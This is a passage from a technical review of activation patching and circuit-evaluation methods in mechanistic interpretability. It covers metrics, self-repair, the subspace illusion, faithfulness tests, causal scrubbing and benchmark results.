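Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran such checks on each model and required a pass before starting. Their test patch moved a logit by 30.55 in Qwen2.5 7B and by 25.72 in Llama 3.1 8B. For a third model, DeepSeek with 32 billion parameters, they list checks of log-probabilities and determinism but no test patch. They later found no reliable effect of their main intervention in Llama or DeepSeek. The Llama result is easier to interpret because the test patch confirmed that the patching code worked in that model.

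An experiment that gives identical results every time on one machine may give different results on another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reran one GPT-2 experiment with the same code on a different GPU, and several of its detection scores, which run from 0 to 1, changed by up to 0.21. The paper attributes this to small numerical differences in how the computer finds and trains directions, so the problem mainly affects interventions that involve training.

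### Restoring and inserting

A patch can go in either direction. Restoring means copying a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the clean answer comes back. Inserting means copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the model stops giving the clean answer. Many papers call these denoising and noising, even when no random noise is involved.

The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose the model produces "Tokyo" only when component A supplies Japan and component B supplies the request for a capital. The corrupted prompt has to change both, as in "The currency of the country where paella originated is". Restoring A alone turns this into a question about Japan's currency, and restoring B alone turns it into one about Spain's capital, so neither brings back "Tokyo". But inserting either corrupted activation into the clean run stops the model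 from producing "Tokyo".

Now suppose attention heads A and B both carry information about Japan to the last position, and either one is enough. Restoring either brings back "Tokyo". If we insert a corrupted activation at only one of them, the model still answers "Tokyo" because the other head still works.

| | Restore A or B alone | Insert a corrupted A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | No effect, so it misses both | Answer breaks, so it finds both |
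| Either enough (OR) | Answer returns, so it finds both | No effect, so it misses both |

A zero in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. It costs little to run both.

Restoring also favours late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the next position, and one neuron, which turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's output in the clean run. Restoring only the head doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. So when restoring a late component brings back the answer, earlier components may have done most of the computation.

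### Noise or a matched prompt

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known early use of patching. Causal tracing corrupts the run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", so it needs no second prompt. It then restores MLP activations from the clean run in several neighbouring layers. Restoring them had the largest effects at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, and Meng and colleagues proposed that the model recalls facts there.

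Zhang and Nanda repeated this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts, in which one subject replaces another. The effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly at around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with matched prompts.

They found a likely reason by studying GPT-2 Small on the two-name task that Ferrando and Voita also used, which has sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads copy the answer, "Mary", from earlier in the sentence. In ordinary runs these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Other heads normally direct the copying heads to the right name. Restoring these other heads recovered the full logit difference after a matched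 swap (1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49). The noise seems to have damaged the mechanism as well as removing the information.

Results from noise can still be right. In some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, the matched prompts gave the sharper peak. But the amount of noise matters a lot, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still give the correct answer with slightly less noise than causal tracing used. A matched prompt is the better default, with noise as a fallback when no replacement has the same number of tokens.

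The results also depend on which word is replaced. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three known answer-copying heads. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with nearly every version of the method.

### Logits or probabilities

Suppose "Tokyo" and "Madrid" share all the probability in the example above. The logit differences of 4.0, −2.0 and 2.5 then correspond to probabilities for "Tokyo" of 0.98, 0.12 and 0.92. The same patch recovers 93% of the gap in probability but 75% of the gap in logit difference. Measuring probability overstates the effect of a component that moves the logit difference across zero and understates the effects of components that change it when either answer is already well ahead.

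Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the answer. GPT-2 Small has two heads that reduce the score of the correct name. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the average probability of that name in the corrupted run was 0.03. A probability can't go below zero, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. The probability metric missed one of the two heads, though both were detectable with the logit difference.

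The logit difference can make damage look like recovery. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model will tend to pull the two logits together. In the example, moving the difference from −2.0 to 0 gives a recovery of 0.33, even though the patch restored no information about Japan. Recording both logits, or preferably both log-probabilities, helps detect this problem. If the value for "Madrid" falls and the value for "Tokyo" doesn't rise, damage is a good explanation.

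Accuracy is too coarse for a search, because a patch that moved the logit difference from −2.0 to −0.1 would still count as a failure. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics conflict.

### Positions, windows and paths

The claim that facts arise at the subject's last token depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of restoring MLPs at that token by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens. With matched prompts, the ratio was 4.33 in probability but 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 in probability but 0.77 in logit difference, where the middle tokens had the larger effect.

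Restoring several neighbouring layers at once also makes an effect look more localised. In GPT-2 XL, windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or the patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the effect can be attributed only to the whole window. Results are easier to interpret if single layers are patched first and the window is widened only if the effects are small.

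Ordinary patching also doesn't reveal how a component affects the answer, because the change reaches every later part of the model. Path patching restricts the change to one route. Suppose head A carries the information "Japan" and a later head B also matters. B might pass A's information on to the output, or A might write to the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A and B gives the same results in both cases. With path patching, the experimenter can let A's new value reach only the output, while B and every other later component keep their previous values. If the answer changes, A affects the output directly.

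A sensible order is to patch the residual stream first, then single heads and MLPs, and then use path patching on the few that matter.

### Controls around a positive result

An experiment by Mishra and colleagues illustrates how much the choice of control matters. They gave Qwen2.5 7B physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the torque of an unconnected wrench, and measured how much changing that detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer. On 20 problems where this drop was large, knocking out four attention heads in layer 16 gave a mean recovery of 1.87, almost all of it due to one head.

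| Intervention | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Four heads in layer 16 | 1.87 |
| Random changes of equal size at the same place | 0.02 |
| Same knockout in another layer | 0.37 |
| Activations from an unrelated problem | −0.04 |
| Activations from a problem with the same answer | 0.41 |
| Activations from a problem with an irrelevant detail that has no effect | 0.59 |

The effect looks about ninety times as large as the control when the control is random changes, but it is about three times as large when the control uses activations from a problem whose detail has no effect. The second comparison is fairer because the control is tougher, and the result is still convincing. Accuracy on 40 other problems barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.713, so the intervention is unlikely to have damaged the model generally.

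A recovery of 1.87 means the intervention overshot and the model became more confident with the distracting values than with the original one, so it isn't better than a recovery of 1. Capping each problem's recovery at 1 gives a mean of 0.97.

### Attribution patching

A full sweep needs a separate run for every head, layer and position, which adds up quickly in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

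estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) · gradient

The gradient is the slope of the logit difference with respect to the old activation. The estimate is exact if the logit difference changes linearly between the two activations, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Suppose a head at the last position attends only to "sushi" and one other token. Its weight on "sushi" is σ(s), where s is the difference between its two attention scores and σ is the function 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). The head adds 4 × σ(s) to the logit difference. In the clean run s is 10, so the weight is almost exactly 1. Inserting a corrupted value lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.12, which reduces the logit difference by 3.5. But at s = 10 the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.000045. The estimate is

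4 × (−2 − 10) × 0.000045 = −0.002

The method reports almost nothing for a head that supplies most of the answer.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified this saturation of attention as one of two common failures of attribution patching. Their corrected version, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a component's direct effect on the answer is +2, and the gradient-based estimate of its effect through a later component is −2. The estimated total is zero. If the later component's response levels off, so that the effect through it is only −1.2, the true total is +0.8. AtP* repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that the two terms don't cancel in every pass.

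Both failures make important components look unimportant. Attribution patching is a good way to decide what to patch first, but a low score isn't enough to rule a component out. Anyone who uses it should run real patches on the top-ranked components and on a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

### When other components compensate

Even an exact intervention can understate what a component does. When researchers ablate a head, later components often change their output and partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which later components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.9.

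The components that compensate are hard to find by testing components one at a time, for the same reason that inserting fails in the OR case. GPT-2 Small has eight documented backup heads for the task with John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the model's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, which separated the backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.60. When it first removed the three main heads and ranked the remaining heads by how much their effects had increased, the AUC rose to 0.94.

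The name "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components are active all along and push against the answer. Removing the signal they respond to releases the brake. They tested this on true/false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where one or two neurons carry about half of the effect. They varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and found that the contribution of most later components followed a straight line:

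contribution = own + γ × λ

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. The component contributes −1 in a normal run, 1 when the signal is absent and 3 when it is reversed. If we looked only at an ablation, the component would appear to become active, even though its rule never changed.

The type of ablation then affects how much repair appears. Setting an activation to zero, setting it to its average and copying it from another prompt can give λ different values. If those values were 0.5, 0 and −1, the same component would seem to compensate by 1, 2 and 4.

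Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 pushed against the signal. The researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may be quite different in other components. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit.

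Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M one at a time. The backup heads then contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so direct inhibition by the retrieval heads probably doesn't fully explain it.

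When a single ablation has a small effect, a second test is needed. One option is to ablate the suspected backups at the same time. Another is to measure the effect at several ablation strengths, which shows whether the response is gradual or sudden.

### Activations the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that unnatural activations are common across many kinds of intervention. They can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. But they can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, so that the intervention gives the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

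Nobody knows which pathways an ordinary model leaves unused, so Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, but an intervention could activate them. Switching a pathway off afterwards showed exactly which successes had depended on it.

An activation's distance from natural ones was not a useful warning sign of a false success in a task that asked for "he" or "she". Two measures of that distance identified false successes less well than chance, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. The false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. This may be because a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change switch the answer.

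Liu and Chen got better results by checking downstream neurons. They limited each one to the range of values it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This detected most pathways that pushed single neurons out of their range, with AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00. The AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

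On unmodified models, none of the successful full patches failed the test. This is only partly reassuring for ordinary patching, because in the models with planted pathways, the test flagged 80 to 94% of the false successes that involved out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of other false successes.

### The subspace illusion

Many studies patch only one direction of an activation, often one found by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, adjusts a direction until patching along it gives the answer that the other prompt would give. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching such a direction can change the answer even when the model doesn't use the activation to determine its answer.

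Suppose an activation has two entries, and is (2, 0) in the clean run and (−2, 0) in the corrupted run. The later layers don't use the first entry. They add the second entry to the logit for "Tokyo", but it is zero in both runs, so the activation contributes nothing to the answer in either.

Patching along the diagonal (1, 1) gives an activation that matches the clean one along that diagonal and the corrupted one at right angles to it. The only such vector is (0, 2), which raises the logit for "Tokyo" by 2. The patch therefore uses a difference that doesn't affect the model's output to activate a direction that is otherwise inactive.

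Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. In the task with John and Mary, DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little. They argue that MLP layers are especially prone to this because many directions in their hidden activations have no effect on the next matrix's output. They also found a residual stream direction for the same information, which held up under further tests, so they don't reject the method altogether.

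Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. A test based on the definition would therefore reject some good explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

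Part of this dispute is about what counts as being used. We can also describe the idle second entry as two directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), that each affect the answer but whose effects always cancel. In that case, the model represents the information and then discards it. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider it implausible for nearly every MLP layer along a route.

Liu and Chen's experiments give each side some support. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task went through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the share was at most about 7%, perhaps because the natural signal there is strong. So training does use an idle pathway when that is the easier way to the answer. The evidence that unmodified models contain many such pathways is weaker. In Pythia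 6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks when they barred it from the strongest natural directions, but none of those successes relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons when they barred only a few directions.

A simple check that doesn't require settling the argument is to patch the whole activation at the same place. In the example, this gives (2, 0) and has no effect, while the diagonal patch adds 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Here, patching along (1, −1) gives (0, −2), which exactly cancels the +2.

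Tanyel and Ayvaz find cases throughout published work where patching a trained direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. On one benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Most of this excess comes from the standard DAS training goal, which rewards larger effects without limit. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared. A trained direction that scores higher than the whole activation is therefore not stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept, and a paper that reports only one of the two scores leaves out the most useful comparison.

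### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that location should also be the best place to change it. Following this reasoning, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose an MLP layer, then made a small change to its weights so that the model gave a different answer.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that editing a fact also works in layers where tracing doesn't locate it. The strength of the tracing result at a layer didn't predict how well an edit there would succeed.

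Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to making this kind of edit to its weights. An edit to a layer that never held the fact can therefore activate an idle pathway, just as a patch can. If this is right, a successful edit is poor evidence about where the fact was stored.

The tracing could still be right, because it measures which activations carry the fact in an ordinary run. Editing tests where changing the weights can force a new answer, which may be possible in many places. Someone who wants to edit a model should compare layers by editing them.

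Steering methods based on patching have a similar problem. One method uses patching to find the attention heads that carry a task, such as translating into French, and then adds their average output to the model's activations on a new prompt. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested this method and a close relative on 36 models from 14 families, far more than the original studies had used. The results varied widely between models, even after extensive tuning, so a location found by patching in one model should be tested again before anyone relies on it in another.

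## Testing whether a set of components explains a behaviour

Patching can show that individual components affect an answer, but it can't show that a particular set of them accounts for the whole behaviour, which is what researchers claim when they call the set a circuit.

The best-known example is the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for the sentences about John and Mary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked it out largely by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and proposed three tests that later work has built on.

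### The indirect-object circuit

The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. On average, the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output to the heads responsible for each step. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the last token, S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) use this record to steer the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

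The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. Induction heads and previous token heads provide another way to detect the repeated name. The circuit also includes the two heads that lower the correct name's score and the eight backup heads described in earlier sections.

The circuit includes only attention heads. All the MLPs kept running in these experiments, and knocking out every MLP after the first left the model unable to do the task. So even a perfect score would show that these are the right heads, but not that they do the task alone.

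### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C is left working. C∖K is the circuit without the heads in K. Wang and colleagues knock out a head by replacing its output with its average output over similar sentences that contain three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

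Faithfulness requires this gap to be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, this should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Minimality requires every head to matter in at least one situation. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some K for which this is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

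One test isn't enough. Suppose, for example, that head S finds the name to avoid, and that heads A and B can each copy the other name.

| What is left working | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 3.5 |
| Whole model without A | 3.3 |
| S, A and B | 3.4 |
| S and A | 3.2 |
| S and B | 3.1 |
| S alone | 0.1 |

The circuit {S, A} does well on faithfulness, since its score of 3.2 is only 0.3 below the full model's 3.5. When A is removed from both, the circuit's score drops to 0.1, but the model's stays at 3.3 because B, which is not in the circuit, still works. The incompleteness score is the difference, 3.2, which indicates that the circuit is missing part of the mechanism.

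Adding B lowers that score to 3.3 − 3.1 = 0.2. B also passes the minimality test, because removing it after A has been removed lowers the logit difference from 3.1 to 0.1. Removing B from {S, A, B} while A is still present lowers the logit difference by only 3.4 − 3.2 = 0.2, so B would look unnecessary if it were tested only that way.

For the real circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. This is where the often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance comes from. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low enough that some heads passed by changing the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

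The completeness results were weaker. A set of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. But when they built subsets one head at a time to maximise the score, it reached 3.09, almost the model's entire logit difference. They found these subsets, which mixed heads from several groups, hard to interpret.

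"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it. Random and group knockouts showed that it was incomplete and therefore the worse explanation.

Backups also distort the ranking of the heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patched whole groups of heads in this circuit. The backups appeared far more important than the name movers, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14. When the researchers also held samples of later components at their original values, which limits compensation, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

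Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% before. When the added sentence repeated "John" a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

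### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure comes from one way of running the faithfulness test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Cut connections between components instead of knocking out whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
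| Knock out heads at every token position, not just the positions outside the circuit | Lower |
| Take the average over more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

Some combinations gave more than 100%, which means that the circuit scored the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the whole model did. Others gave less than 0%, which means that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

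Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so the fairest test cuts all the other connections at those positions. The median result of that test was well over 100%. The cut connections must, on balance, have pushed the model away from the right answer, so the circuit leaves out part of what the model does on these sentences.

The order of averaging can change the result substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit's average is 89% of the model's. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

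An average can also hide poor results on single prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. (Those probably come from prompts where the model has almost no preference, so the division is by a number close to zero.)

Often none of these versions is simply correct, because the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny model with known workings, in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its value is replaced with zero, because that destroys the positions, but not if its value is replaced with one from another prompt, because that changes nothing.

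The same applies to the sentences about John and Mary. If activations are set to zero, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name comes next. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences supplies that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

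### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far check which heads take part but not what they pass to each other, so an explanation can name the right heads and still be wrong about what they do.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe causal scrubbing as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information is present at every part of a model and how the model combines it. Any such hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head passes on only the position of the repeated name, its outputs on any two sentences with the repeated name in the same place should be interchangeable.

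The test works roughly as follows.

1. Draw the hypothesis as a small diagram of variables, such as "position of the repeated name", and match each variable to a part of the model.
2. Start at the output. For each part that feeds into it, pick a random prompt on which the variable has the same value, and use the activation from that prompt.
3. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from any random prompt.
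4. Do the same for whatever feeds into those parts, with newly chosen prompts, back to the input tokens.
5. Compare the model's performance with its normal performance. If it is much worse, some of the differences between the prompts mattered after all.

Wang and colleagues did something close to a single step of this. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions. The effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the position information instead, the effect was at least 88% of that same baseline. This supports the claim that these heads pass on a position rather than a name, which the faithfulness score could not have shown.

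To use causal scrubbing, a researcher has to state, for every part of the model, which differences between prompts that part ignores. A claim that a head "helps to detect repeats" is too vague. The full test also takes a lot of computation because it treats each path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the test is often impractical. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses the method to test explanations of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model classifies sequences of parentheses.

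A vague hypothesis also makes a good result easier to get. For example, the hypothesis that the whole model turns the prompt into the answer allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score. A good score is only impressive if the hypothesis allowed a lot of swapping, so researchers should report the amount of swapping alongside the score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can't compare methods across papers because each test has so many versions. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, fixes the tasks, the prompts, the replacement activations and the scoring. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

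Both tracks use two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions from the ARC dataset, and the task with two names. The second track adds questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a synthetic model with a known circuit. The benchmark uses a model for a task only if the model's accuracy on that task is at least 75%. Part of the test data is private, so nobody can tune a method on it.

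**How the circuit track scores.** A method ranks all the components or connections of a model, and the benchmark cuts the ranking at nine sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the model. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt, then computes

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing)

where each term is a logit difference and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. Plotting this against circuit size gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

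Faithfulness above 1 improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as if the circuits matched the model perfectly at every size, but its CMD is 0.5, whereas a perfect match would have a CMD of 0. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using CPR to find components that help the model do well, and CMD to find those that explain everything it does, including its mistakes.

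They ran a competition on the benchmark. These are some results for the two-name task.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Filtered connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

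EAP is attribution patching applied to connections. EAP-IG-inputs takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts instead of one, which should help where a single gradient is misleadingly flat. It was the strongest of the older methods on CPR for most tasks. Averaging its scores with those of three other methods did better still on this task. The entry that filtered connections removed those whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and it often had the best CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won. They mention information flow routes as a method suited to this track but leave it out of their comparison.

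Random rankings score about 0.7 on CMD and about 0.25 on CPR. The CPR score is above zero because faithfulness has to rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. EAP's CPR of 0.26 on Qwen is therefore no better than chance.

In the table, the CPR and CMD scores for EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2 can't describe the same circuits. The CPR is 1.85 and the CMD is 0.03, but a curve that averages 1.85 must be at least 0.85 away from 1 on average. Most likely the ranking for CPR puts components that help the answer first, while the ranking for CMD puts those with large effects first, in either direction. Quoting both scores therefore doesn't show that a single circuit is both strong and accurate.

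### The 2026 results and what they reward

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) set a new CPR record, averaging 5.6 on the private test data, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component by training. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-scoring components, patches the rest, and adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference.

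A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits produce a logit difference 5.6 times as large as the whole model does, not that they reproduce the model 5.6 times as well. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness and another: CPR weights all sizes equally, so circuits smaller than a tenth of the model make up only a tenth of the range of sizes, although small circuits are the ones people can hope to understand. They propose a measure that counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight.

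Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the published Matryoshka circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on all 12 combinations of model and task. The Matryoshka circuits had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD. Its average, calculated from the reported totals, was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for Matryoshka, which is worse than a random ranking. The Matryoshka circuits still have some value, because their faithfulness rose at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's did.

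Matryoshka attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself to find the sets of components whose removal most damages the behaviour. Each method does best on the tests that resemble its training, so neither paper's main result shows which circuits are better.

Because of backups, removal is worth testing in its own right. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a score they call kill, which is the loss from patching the circuit divided by the loss from patching every candidate component. They also measure the damage to other tasks:

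net = kill on this task − average kill on the other tasks

The first term is capped at 1, and any improvement on another task counts as zero. If removing a circuit destroys 80% of the performance on the John and Mary task but also 60% of the performance on arithmetic and other tasks, net is only 0.2, because the "circuit" consists mostly of components that other tasks also use.

On Qwen3 1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing those circuits harmed other tasks more than the one they were supposed to explain.

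Patching one head at a time and ranking the heads by signed effect remains a strong baseline. Over 15 combinations of model and task, it averaged 0.64 on kill and 0.47 on net, almost the same as JuntaLearner's default settings (0.65 and 0.48). JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for single-head patching. For a small model, single-head patching is a reasonable first choice.

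### Locating a variable

The benchmark's second track starts from a variable that the model might compute, such as the carried digit in addition. In 27 + 35, the units add to 12, so the carry is 1. In 21 + 34, the carry is 0. If a method has found where the model represents the carry, copying just that part from the model's run on the second sum into its run on the first should change the answer from 62 to 52. The score is the share of prompts on which the output changes as predicted.

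A method first rewrites the activation as a list of features, then chooses which features to copy. The features may be the raw entries of the activation vector (which the benchmark calls neurons), sparse-autoencoder features, or directions from distributed alignment search (DAS). These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers.

| Variable | DAS | Raw entries | Sparse-autoencoder features | Whole activation |
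|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried digit | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Position of the right answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |

In Arad and colleagues' results, raw entries had a higher average than sparse-autoencoder features in all 12 comparisons. At the single best layer, the autoencoder features were ahead in three comparisons, each by one point.

This is an awkward result for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into more meaningful units than the raw entries. The features may still be meaningful, since the test covers only a handful of variables and particular autoencoders, and the carry may not be among the features they learned. But the result shows that a feature with a convincing label isn't necessarily a better place to intervene than a raw entry.

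DAS usually scored highest, which is less surprising because its training uses the variable being tested. Two newer methods from the competition add nonlinear steps to DAS and raised the score for countries on Llama from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible of the two might find almost any variable, even one that the model doesn't compute. The two methods did about equally well, so the extra flexibility helped little here. A natural control is to train the same method on a variable that the model doesn't need to compute and see how high it scores.

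### When several circuits pass

All these tests can reject a circuit, but passing them doesn't show that no other circuit would pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough for researchers to list and check the possible explanations.

The main example is a network that has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 gave the right answer every time when run alone. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 536 different ways on average, for a total of 45,543 readings.

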